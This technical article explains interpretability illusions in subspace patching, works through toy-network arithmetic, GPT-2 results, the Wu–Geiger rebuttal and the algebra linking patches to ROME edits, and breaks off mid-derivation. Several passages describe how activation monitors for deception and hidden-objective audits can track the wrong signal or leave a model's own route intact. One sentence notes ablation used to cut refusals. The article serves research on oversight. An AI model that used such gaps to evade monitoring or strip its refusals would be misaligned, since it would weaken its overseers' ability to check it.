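# Whether illusory intervention subspaces still serve steering, editing and auditing

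## What an illusory subspace is, and what people use directions for

An illusory subspace is a part of a neural network's internal state that changes the output when researchers intervene on it, although the network does not rely on it in normal operation. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs and where. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a popular method for locating a concept inside a language model can instead activate a pathway to the output that the model does not normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion, though other researchers dispute the name.

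The finding also matters outside interpretability, because single directions in a network's internal state have practical uses. Developers change a model's behaviour by shifting its internal state along a direction. They also rewrite facts in a model's weights and build detectors that measure activity along a direction while the model runs. Auditors look for directions when checking whether a model has hidden aims. An illusory direction may be useless for some of this work but fine for the rest.

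### Directions inside a transformer

When a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation with 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and its projection on a direction is how far it extends along that direction. Many researchers expect a model to represent a concept along a direction that involves many neurons. Such a direction is hard to find because the space has infinitely many directions, whereas the number of neurons is finite.

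In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, every token has a running activation called the residual stream. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately, take their input from this stream and add their output back to it. Because each component only adds to the stream, an early component can pass information to a late one without involving the layers in between.

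An MLP layer expands its input into a larger set of hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_out, which shrinks it back to the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, W_out turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it must send at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space, three quarters of the total, to zero. These dimensions form the null space of W_out. A change to the hidden activation that lies wholly in the null space does not change the layer's output, or anything after it. The complementary directions, which do affect the output, form the row space.

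### Patching a whole activation, and patching a direction

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, is the usual way to test whether a component matters for a behaviour. In an example from Makelov and his co-authors, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are.

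A subspace patch overwrites only part of the activation. Take two inputs A and B with activations act_A and act_B, and a direction v of length one. Write p_A and p_B for the projections of the two activations on v. Patching from A into B along v replaces act_B with

act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

The amount along v takes the value it had on input A, and everything at right angles to v stays as it was on input B.

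The remaining problem is to find v. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search, or DAS. It rotates the activation into new coordinates, overwrites some of them with values from another input, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the patched model gives the answers that a hypothesised algorithm predicts, while the model's weights stay fixed. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both equal, or both unequal), DAS found subspaces whose patches gave the predicted answer every time. Patches found by a brute-force search over groups of neurons gave it 60% of the time.

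Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random, untrained weights, which performed the same task at chance. DAS failed when the hidden layers were small, which they took as evidence that the method cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. But when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, the success rate of the patches rose. Evidently, a search scored only on the output can find a subspace that changes the output as intended even in an untrained network, provided the hidden layer is large enough.

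### How a patch can succeed for the wrong reason

A patch along v can change the output only if the projection on v differs between the two inputs (otherwise p_A − p_B is zero) and later parts of the model respond to a change along v. A faithful direction, one that carries the feature in normal operation and that later components use, meets both conditions by itself.

Makelov and colleagues observed that a direction can both vary with the input and affect the output by combining two directions that each have only one of these properties. The first, called disconnected, varies with the input but cannot affect the output, for example because it lies in the null space of W_out. The second, called dormant, hardly varies on normal inputs but would change the output if pushed to an unusual value. Patching along the disconnected direction does nothing because no later component responds to it, and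 patching along the dormant direction does almost nothing because its value is about the same on both inputs. When the patch is along a direction halfway between the two, the disconnected half supplies a difference between the inputs. The patch adds that difference along the whole mixed direction, which moves the dormant half to a value it never takes in ordinary use. This mixture is an illusory direction. Makelov and colleagues prove that, for a perfectly dormant direction, equal parts give the strongest effect, because at an angle α from the disconnected direction, the push on the dormant one is proportional to cos α · sin α, which peaks at 45 degrees.

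Their toy network is small enough to check by hand. It takes one number x, multiplies it by w1 = (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, and combines these with weights w2 = (0, 2, 1) into one output:

x → (x, 0, x) → 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The network returns its input. The first hidden unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second has an output weight of 2 but is dormant, since it is always zero. The third carries the signal. Patching the third unit from an input x′ into an input x gives the hidden state (x, 0, x′) and the desired output, x′.

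Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third unit altogether. The two projections are x′/√2 and x/√2, so the patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two units. The hidden state becomes

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. That is exactly what patching the third unit gave. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the hidden state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5, while the unit that normally carries the signal still holds its old value of 1.

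The two patches yield the same output, x′. Comparing either with a patch that swaps the entire hidden layer doesn't help distinguish them, because that patch also yields x′. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point this out in *Whose Effect Is It?* and conclude that the illusion concerns the mechanism rather than the size of the effect.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if the toy model's hidden layer is described in suitably rotated coordinates, (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes the direction that carries the input to the output, and the other two coordinates become a disconnected and dormant pair. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the original units. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, and the case for calling a direction illusory rests on treating heads and layers as meaningful units.

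### The case in GPT-2 small

The main real example uses a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had traced how GPT-2 small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream about which name occurs twice and whether it came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in later layers use the signal to pick out the other name and copy it to the output. Single MLP layers seemed to matter little, because the model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues knocked out any one of them except the first.

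Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carries the position signal, once in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream just after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and tested on names, objects and sentence templates that DAS had not seen. They measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong name. It averages about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. A 100% cut would bring the average difference to zero, and a larger cut means that the model tends to score the wrong name higher.

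| What the patch replaces | Cut in logit difference, layer 8 MLP | Cut in logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its row-space part alone | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its null-space part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP column shows the pattern the theory predicts. Removing the null-space part of the direction eliminates most of the effect, even though that part cannot affect the output. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name. The two parts of the direction have similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), and the null-space part separates the two name orders much more sharply than the row-space part does. "Dormant" is only approximately true here, since a 13.5% cut remains without the null-space part. The full 46.7% cut flipped only 4.2% of predictions by itself,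 but Makelov and colleagues still count it as large for one component at one token, because several components usually share a signal like this one.

The effect also persists under the same test in the residual stream. Later components together read every part of the stream, so the researchers used a stand-in for the row space, the 192 dimensions that feed the queries of the three main name-copying heads. Restricting the direction to those dimensions weakens its effect only slightly. The direction is also close to the one to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that even this validated direction moves the output further than patching the entire residual stream does. A learned direction can therefore be faithful and still have a larger effect than the network itself produces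 with it. They attribute such excesses largely to training objectives that keep rewarding a bigger effect.

Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the layer 8 MLP carries position information after all, in two signals that normally cancel. They doubt it partly because of a further experiment. They drew random weights for a substitute MLP, scaled so that its output had the usual size, and trained a DAS direction on its hidden activations. They left the real layer in place and added to its output only the change that the patch made in the random MLP's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the original had. Random weights contain no information about the task, so the direction must exist because of the layer's position between the heads that send the signal and the heads that use it.

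In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue informally that any MLP layer in such a position should contain an illusory direction. The feature is already present in the residual stream that enters the layer, and the nonlinearity blurs it without erasing it, so some hidden direction in the large null space of W_out will vary with the feature. W_out also has full rank, so some hidden direction can produce any given residual-stream direction, including the one that later heads use. The experiments cover only two tasks, this one and factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, where the same algebra connects patches to permanent weight edits. The researchers advise searching in the residual stream, where a signal cannot bypass the patch, and checking any direction by more than its effect on the output.

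### What people ask of a direction

The discussion so far concerns directions as explanations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, also lists more practical goals, including monitoring and auditing AI systems and controlling their behaviour more precisely. Four uses of directions are relevant here, and they have different requirements.

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations at run time to change its behaviour. A related method, directional ablation, removes an activation's component along one direction, and researchers have used it to make chat models refuse fewer requests. Steering works if pushing along the direction changes the model's behaviour as intended, preferably without changing its other behaviour, whether or not the model used that direction before the intervention.

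Fact editing permanently changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It replaces the output matrix W of one MLP layer with W + ab^T, which adds the output a in proportion to how strongly the hidden activation matches b. Editing also requires an intervention that works, although an edit has to keep working across rephrasings and related questions. Makelov and colleagues exempt editing from their criticism because an edit is supposed to alter the model. They consider it a mistake to infer from a successful edit that the layer had stored the fact.

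A monitor reads a model's activations without changing them, often by projecting them on one direction, and flags values that suggest some state or behaviour, such as deception. Its reading has to track that state or behaviour, and success at steering is poor evidence that it does. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reports an example from three instruction-tuned models that were asked whether sums were correct. DAS found a subspace that could steer wrong verdicts towards right ones, and it looked like a representation of arithmetic truth. But on new examples, a detector trained on that subspace did no better than chance at separating true sums from false ones, while a detector for the model's own verdict was perfect. A monitor built on that subspace to detect truth would instead detect the answer the model was about to give.

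A hidden-objective audit tries to find out whether a model pursues a goal it does not disclose. This requires more of a direction than other uses do, because the auditor wants to know how the model works when nobody intervenes. If a patch makes the model act on some goal, that may show only that the intervention can cause the behaviour. Removing a behaviour is no more reliable as evidence, because an edit trained to eliminate it might suppress it through a route the model does not normally use and leave the model's own route in place. Tanyel and Ayvaz list this possibility as an open problem, and they caution that their measurements cover patches and do not carry over to steering, editing or ablation.

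So a direction can have any of three properties: pushing along it changes behaviour, reading it tracks a state, or it shows how the model normally works. An illusory direction has the first, at least under patching, and by definition lacks the third. Which of the four uses don't need the third property, and does passing a test for one property give any evidence that a direction has the others?

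## What theory says about pushing, removing and reading an illusory direction

Makelov and colleagues work out only the patch in the toy network, but the other uses of a direction follow from the same weights in a line or two of arithmetic. The hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. The illusory direction is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which puts equal weight on the disconnected first unit and the dormant second unit.

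### The toy network under each use

Steering adds αv to the hidden state, which becomes (x + α/√2, α/√2, x), and the output becomes x + √2α. An equal push along the faithful third unit gives x + α. The illusory direction therefore steers, and in this case more strongly than the faithful one, but only because the dormant unit has an output weight of 2. The part of the push along the disconnected unit has no effect on the output, so a push of the same size along the dormant unit alone would do more, giving x + 2α. Unlike patching, steering needs no difference between inputs, because α sets the size of the push.

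The same holds in the hidden activations of a transformer's MLP layer, where W_out discards the null-space part of any vector a developer adds. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that W_out maps their illusory direction to roughly the faithful direction in the residual stream, although the layer does not normally write to that direction. Pushing along the illusory direction should therefore reach the same name-copying heads as pushing along the faithful one.

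Directional ablation along v removes a projection of x/√2, so the state becomes (x/2, −x/2, x) and the output becomes −x + x = 0. The output is zero only because ablation pushes the dormant unit to −x/2, which cancels the signal from the third unit. Setting units one and two to zero together removes everything v is made of, but the state is then (0, 0, x) and the output is still x. Removing the third unit also gives 0, so directional ablation makes v seem as necessary as the unit that carries the signal.

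A monitor that reads v gets x/√2, which correlates perfectly with the signal on every normal input but comes entirely from the disconnected first unit. If something changes only the third unit, making the state (x, 0, z), the output becomes z while the reading stays at x/√2. No input to this network can produce that state, because the first and third units copy the same number. Steering along the third unit does produce it, and in a larger model further training or unfamiliar inputs might too. So a monitor can be accurate on every available test example without reading what the model uses.

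| Direction | Output after a push of α | Output after removal | Reading | Output after removal, third unit at z | Reading, third unit at z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit (disconnected) | x | x | x | z | x |
| Second unit (dormant) | x + 2α | x | 0 | z | 0 |
| v (illusory) | x + √2α | 0 | x/√2 | z − x | x/√2 |
| Third unit (faithful) | x + α | 0 | x | 0 | z |

Ablation along v also stops working in the changed state. It subtracts the value in the first unit, so the output is z − x instead of 0. Steering still works and gives z + √2α. Suppressing a behaviour by removing an illusory direction therefore depends on a correlation that steering doesn't need.

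The faithful third unit can also fail as a monitor. If an intervention sets the dormant unit to s, the output becomes x + 2s, but the third unit stays at x. The reading along v does change, to (x + s)/√2.

A formula from Tanyel and Ayvaz puts these results in one place. Let w be the sensitivity of the output to each hidden unit and Δ the difference between the two inputs' hidden states. To first order (exactly, in this linear network), a patch along a direction d of length one changes the output by

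(w · d)(d · Δ)

Steering depends only on w · d, and the contrast in a monitor's readings depends only on d · Δ. Patching needs both, and so does ablation, which amounts to a patch from an all-zero state. A successful patch is therefore evidence that pushing along d will change the output and that readings along d differ between inputs like those in the experiment. It does not show that the two factors come from the same part of d, as a faithful direction requires.

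The formula also shows why searching for the largest patch effect is a poor way to find either tool. In the toy network, the best steering direction is w, (0, 2, 1)/√5, which gives √5 ≈ 2.24 units of output per unit of push. Readings vary most along (1, 0, 1)/√2. Tanyel and Ayvaz's theorem places the direction with the largest patch effect halfway between these two, at about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Patching along it has 2.08 times the effect of replacing the whole hidden layer. A search for the largest effect would return this mixture, which is neither v nor the faithful unit.

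### Whether "illusory" is the right word

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the name and to much of the evidence. Atticus Geiger, first author of the paper that introduced DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it criticises.

Wu and colleagues begin their reply with the null-space test, in which a large loss of effect after removing a direction's null-space part counts as a sign of illusion. They apply it to the toy network's third unit, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as plainly faithful. This direction splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x′ = 5 into x = 1 gives 5 along the whole direction but only 1.8 along the row-space part. The faithful direction therefore fails the test, because it keeps only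 20% of its effect without the null-space part.

That figure depends on whether the row-space part is rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, whereas a subspace patch uses a direction of length one. Rescaled, the row-space part is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the patch gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this network it removes the loss. The toy's row space has only one dimension, so the illusory direction has the same rescaled row-space part and also keeps its whole effect. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40%, twice as much as the faithful one. Either way, the test can't pick out the faithful direction here, which is roughly what the reply was meant to show.

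Makelov and his co-authors could reply that the toy's third unit stands in for the residual stream, which bypasses the MLP layer, and that the test is meant for directions inside the layer. If only units one and two belong to the layer, the row-space part of v is the dormant unit, and patching along it does nothing, as the theory predicts. In GPT-2 small the row space has 768 dimensions, so the test is not trivial there, and Wu and colleagues themselves say that the original code rescaled the parts. The large drop in effect when the null-space part is removed still needs an explanation.

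But this answer assumes that the edge of the layer is a real boundary, and Makelov and colleagues admit that the word "illusory" depends on that assumption. Without it, zeroing units one and two is weak evidence against v, because an equally simple removal makes the faithful unit look illusory too. If we remove the third unit and the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2, the state becomes (x/2, x/2, 0), which lies entirely along v, and the output is still x.

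Wu and colleagues describe the toy network as computing x − x + x, where v contributes x, (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and the third unit contributes x. Either of the positive terms can count as the copy of the input, with the other two cancelling. More generally, they argue that real inputs produce activations in only part of the available space (in the toy network, the line through (1, 0, 1)), and that this part need not be at right angles to the null space of the later weights. They agree that MLP layers will often contain directions like v, which they regard as "simply facts about how networks work" that interpretability methods ought to discover.

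Makelov and colleagues defend the boundary by pointing out that heads and MLP layers seem to have different functions: heads do most of the computation in tasks that manipulate text from the prompt, while researchers have linked MLP layers to recalling facts and common word pairs. Makelov and colleagues would also be surprised if every MLP layer between the sender and the receiver of a signal took part in the computation, since the circuits traced so far involve few components. This seems a good reason to doubt that all such directions are meaningful, but a weaker reason to doubt any particular one.

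Another option is to learn the subspaces from the data. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) learns a rotation that divides activation space into subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible. By that standard, v is a bad choice of subspace in the toy network, because v and the space at right angles to it both carry x. The third unit alone is just as bad, since the first unit duplicates it. The first and third units would have to stay in the same subspace, and patching both gives x′, as expected. This avoids the illusion by keeping the two copies of x together, so it doesn't identify which copy is the real one.

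### How strong the evidence from real models is

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 small is thin. The MLP direction flips only about 4% of answers, although the model gets about 92% right without intervention. They interpret the low flip rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own runs, DAS reached 70% in the residual stream and again 4% in the MLP layer. They distrust the logit difference because it can shrink without changing behaviour. If two names share all the probability and a patch lowers the right name's share from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

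The model in this example starts with nearly even odds. GPT-2 small typically gives the right name odds of about 33 to 1, and the illusory patch lowers them to roughly 6 to 1, a considerable change even though the right name usually remains more likely. This change also comes from only one of several components. Makelov and colleagues count four heads that write the position signal and three that do most of the reading.

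Results in the reply suggest that one component rarely flips an answer alone. When Wu and colleagues trained DAS directions in individual layer 8 heads, the patches flipped 0% of answers. Patching together the two heads in that layer that Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the position signal flipped less than 20%. If a flip rate of 4% meant that the MLP layer had no structure, a rate of 0% would rule out heads that both sides accept as part of the mechanism.

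Larger subspaces show the same pattern with larger numbers. Makelov and colleagues trained a 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP layer, and patching it cut the logit difference by 62% and flipped 13% of answers. They then split each direction into null-space and row-space parts and patched their 200-dimensional span, so that the null-space parts could no longer drive the row-space parts. This cut the logit difference by only 17% and flipped 2% of answers. The same treatment barely affected a 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, where the flips fell from 89% to 86%.

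Overfitting is a more serious worry. In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues remark that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. In the longer version, a direction that DAS learned from sentences with only two names did much better on those sentences than on new ones. It even had a small effect in layers that should carry no position signal. But the main MLP direction worked on unseen names and templates, so overfitting can't fully explain its effect.

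This objection applies more strongly to the experiments on factual recall, because the researchers used DAS to learn each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction supports only the uninteresting hypothesis that the patched model returns the other fact's answer. They suspect that many directions could do this, and they would not expect any of them to work on other facts.

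The dispute matters less for steering than for auditing. Both sides accept that intervening on these directions can change the output, and Wu and colleagues say well-supported cases would be interesting as evidence of latent causal structure. Latent structure is enough for steering, but an auditor wants to know what the model does without intervention, so the disagreement about units remains a problem.

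### When leaving the normal range does harm

Illusory and faithful directions both take the network to states that no input produces, though this is part of the reason illusory directions look suspicious. Normal states of the toy network have the form (x, 0, x), but steering along the third unit, which is a faithful direction, gives (x, 0, x + α). Only a push along (1, 0, 1) would keep the network in a normal state.

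Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent and find that they are common. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, a patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) creates (r, r), which lies outside the disc, r√2 from the centre. Every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates has this problem. Three popular methods also produced divergence in practice: adding the difference between two class averages, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses an activation as a few active features), and a version of DAS that learns the size of its subspace.

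Divergence can be harmless, for instance when it lies in the null space of the next weight matrix. Grant and colleagues extend this to the "behavioural null-space", the set of changes that leave the result of all later computation the same for every activation under consideration. Even these changes can be harmful if the claim is about an intermediate step, because they may disturb that step and then disappear by the end. And a researcher who wants to show that a direction has no effect has to push along it. Grant and colleagues conclude that harm depends on the claim the intervention is supposed to support, so no complete list of harmless divergences is possible until that claim is fixed.

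Grant and colleagues illustrate "pernicious" divergence with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. The outputs of three hidden units, each active only when its input is positive, add up to a score, and a positive score means A. Adding the difference between the class averages, a common way to build steering vectors, makes the network classify both class B examples as A. In one of them, the whole score comes from a unit that is never active for natural class A inputs. When Grant and colleagues move the activation back to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, that unit becomes inactive and the network no longer classifies the example as A. Adding the vector therefore produces the answer A in both examples, but in at least one it doesn't show how the network recognises A.

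A divergent state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, which Grant and colleagues call dormant behavioural changes. They extend the network with a third class, C, and a number c that represents the context. After the intervention, A and B tie at 0.25, with ties going to A, while C scores c − 0.5. The network answers A when c is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the intervention, C cannot win when c is below 1. Someone who tested the vector only at low values of c would see the change from B to A but miss that the vector had also made C easier to trigger.

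Patching has a related limitation even without divergence. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses patches at one site at a time. When the effects of several sites combine as a cubic function, such patches can miss the terms in which sites interact, which make up 30% of the terms for two sites and 71% for five. An effect measured with the rest of the network in one state may therefore not hold in another state.

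These examples suggest that whether steering with an illusory direction is harmless depends on the context. In an MLP layer, the disconnected half of the direction is safe in any context, while the dormant half causes all the steering and all the risk. Because the dormant half hardly varies in ordinary use, ordinary testing shows almost nothing about what else it might affect. A faithful direction takes many values in ordinary use, so some of its side effects should already be visible, at least if the push stays within the usual range. This is a reason to prefer a faithful direction for steering when one is available, even though steering doesn't require one.

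Keeping interventions closer to natural activations is a partial remedy. Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on the term alone cut divergence by more than three quarters, and the resulting directions transferred better to classes outside the training set. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless.

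A developer can show that a steering vector has the intended effect on a set of prompts, and that result holds even if the vector came from an illusory subspace. To show that the vector does nothing else, the developer would need to test every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible. They recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and testing interventions in varied contexts, and they expect large evaluation sets to be enough for many practical projects. A developer can also switch off a steering vector wherever it has unwanted effects, whereas an edit to the weights applies to every input.

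## Why a one-dimensional patch and a rank-one edit are nearly the same operation

A rank-one weight edit applies to every input, but on a single token it works much like a one-dimensional subspace patch. Both add a multiple of a fixed vector to an MLP layer's output, and the multiple depends on the hidden activation's component along some direction. If W is the layer's output matrix W_out, a patch along v adds a multiple of Wv that depends on the component along v. The edit W + ab^T adds a multiple of the vector a that depends on the component along b, and the designer can choose a and b separately. Makelov and colleagues used this similarity to turn patches into edits and edits into approximate patches. Their results help explain how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact it changes.

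### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME came out of an attempt to find where language models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and added noise to the tokens naming the subject. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27% to about 8.5%. They then restored selected activations to their original values. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, around layer 15, recovered nearly half of the lost probability, and MLP layers contributed far more to this recovery than attention did.

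Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers work like a lookup table. The hidden activation at the last token of "Space Needle" is a key that identifies the subject. W turns this key into a value, an output vector that carries properties of the Space Needle. Attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt. If so, an edit can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris just by changing the value that W returns for this key.

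ROME first computes the key k by averaging the layer's hidden activation at the last token of the subject's name over 50 short texts that end with that name. It uses an average because the words before the name affect the activation slightly.

Next it searches for the new value, v* (unrelated to the patching direction v). This is an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when substituted for the layer's real output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. The search does not require v* to resemble anything the layer normally produces.

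Finally, ROME changes the weights so that the key yields the new value:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk) k^TΣ⁻¹ / (k^TΣ⁻¹k)

Here Σ is the average of xx^T over the layer's hidden activations x on a sample of Wikipedia text, so it measures how large activations usually are in each direction. Multiplying W′ by k makes the fraction equal 1, so W′k = Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*.

Many other edits would also give W′k = v*. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME's is the rank-one edit that changes the layer's output least on everything else. Any edit W + ab^T that meets the condition must satisfy (b·k)a = v* − Wk. Multiplying a by some number and dividing b by it leaves ab^T unchanged, so we can fix the scale by setting b·k = 1 and a = v* − Wk. For any other activation x, the edit adds (b·x)a to the output. The average squared length of this addition is

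|a|² · b^TΣb

If activations average to zero, as Makelov and colleagues assume, this is the total variance that the edit introduces. Since a is already fixed, the task is to minimise b^TΣb while keeping b·k = 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives Σb = λk for some number λ, so b is proportional to Σ⁻¹k, and the condition b·k = 1 sets its length:

b = Σ⁻¹k / (k^TΣ⁻¹k)

This is the row vector in ROME's formula, written as a column.

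This choice of b gives more weight to directions in which the subject stands out from ordinary text. For example, suppose a layer has two hidden units that vary independently around zero, with average squared activations of 9 and 1, and the subject's key is (1, 1). Then b = (0.1, 0.9), so the edit responds to the subject mainly through the second unit, which is usually less active. The edit's average squared activity on ordinary text, b^TΣb, is 0.9, compared with 2.5 if both weights were 0.5.

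Meng and colleagues derived the same update differently. They looked for the matrix that adds the new key-value pair while best preserving all the pairs already in the layer, and they assumed that the trained W is the best least-squares fit to those existing pairs. The least-variance derivation doesn't need this assumption or any stored facts. The old fact could enter the formula only through Wk, which the edit subtracts regardless of what it contains.

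To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". On a test set of 7,500, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in practically every case, and did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For related subjects whose answers should not change, the right answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After the edit about Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known "for inventing the first vaccine", but gave astronomy as the physicist Robert Millikan's field, as it had before.

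### From a patch to an edit

Suppose a patch makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Let u_A be the hidden activation at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" and u_B the one at the last token of "Colosseum". Patching from u_B into u_A along v, a direction of length one, changes the activation to

u_A + ((u_B − u_A)·v)v

The layer multiplies this by W, so its output changes by ((u_B − u_A)·v)Wv. An edit W + ab^T, applied to the original activation u_A, changes the output by (b·u_A)a. The two changes are the same if

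a = ((u_B − u_A)·v)Wv and b·u_A = 1

Therefore, for every one-dimensional patch to an MLP layer's hidden activations, there are rank-one edits that produce exactly the same layer output at that token. Many vectors b satisfy the condition. By the same derivation as before, b = Σ⁻¹u_A / (u_A^TΣ⁻¹u_A) disturbs the rest of the model least, and choosing it gives a ROME edit whose key is u_A and whose value is the patched output.

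The edit depends on the direction v only through a, the change in the layer's output. In the toy network, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output by 4 whether the patch is along the illusory direction or the faithful third unit. Both patches therefore give a = 4 and allow the same choices of b, so the resulting edit can't be used to determine whether the patch's direction was illusory.

The proof covers only one token. The patch changes the activation only at that token, but the edit stays in the weights and adds (b·x)a at every token of every text. The condition b·u_A = 1 does not determine b·x for other activations. Even in another sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the activation at the same word is slightly different, so the edit adds slightly more or less than a.

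Research on how models use their prompts has found the same limit. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low-rank change to a transformer block's MLP weights can exactly reproduce the effect of context in the prompt on the block's output. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends this result from the last position to all positions and finds that different positions need different rank-one changes. A permanent weight change that reproduces an activation's effect at one position may therefore not reproduce it at another.

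Makelov and colleagues therefore tested on GPT-2 XL whether the edit still changes the model's answer. From the first 1,000 CounterFact examples, they kept the facts that the model recalled correctly. They then drew 40 pairs of facts covering eight relations, with both facts in a pair sharing the same relation. For each pair, they used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of an MLP layer. They patched along this direction from the last token of the first subject to the last token of the second, to make the model give the first subject's answer for the second. They repeated this across the model's layers.

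The patches very often succeeded, and they showed the same pattern as the layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small, but more strongly. Patching along the row-space part alone removed the effect, and replacing the whole hidden activation barely changed the model's preference between the two answers. The null-space part had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the difference between the two subjects' activations, compared with about 0.4 for the row-space part.

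Makelov and colleagues then replaced each patch with its equivalent edit and ran the model again. The gap between the scores of the old and new answers stayed almost the same, and so did how often the model switched to the new answer. The edit's additions at other tokens apparently had little effect on the answer. But both measures concern only the edited fact, so they don't show how the edit affects unrelated text.

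Wu and colleagues object that DAS learned each direction from the same pair of facts used to test it. That is a good reason not to treat such a direction as the model's representation of, say, location, but it matters much less for editing. ROME also fits v* to one fact at a time, and an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location isn't expected to change the Colosseum's. The algebra holds for any direction, regardless of how it was found. But an edit must work on new phrasings of its own fact, and the comparison between patches and edits didn't test that. ROME addresses this by averaging its key, and optimising v*, over many texts placed before the prompt, whereas the edit made from a patch takes its key from a single prompt.

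### From an edit to a patch

In the other direction, a patch can only approximate an edit. An edit adds (b·x)a, where a and b can have any length. A patch that sets the projection on v to some value p adds (p − v·x)Wv, where v must have length one. This limits how much a patch can add to the output, and Makelov and colleagues found that the limit makes a true patch too weak in practice to reproduce a ROME edit.

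They therefore relaxed the patch in two ways. They let v have any length and always set p to zero, so that each activation x becomes

x − (v·x)v

Zero is the natural value for p because the edit's contribution then averages to zero if the activations do, whereas any other value would add a constant. When v has length one, this intervention is directional ablation. When v is longer, it overshoots zero and multiplies the amount along v by 1 − |v|². If v has length 3, for example, a projection of 1 becomes −8. The relaxed version is therefore a patch only in a loose sense, although it leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

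Directional ablation of v in an MLP layer's hidden activations x changes the output by −(v·x)Wv. Replacing W with W − (Wv)v^T changes the output by the same amount for every x, so directional ablation applied at every token is exactly a rank-one weight edit.

To imitate a given edit W + ab^T, Makelov and colleagues needed a vector v for which −(v·x)Wv is close to (b·x)a on ordinary activations. The two additions must first point the same way, so Wv has to be a multiple of a. All such vectors have the form

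v = αW⁺a + u

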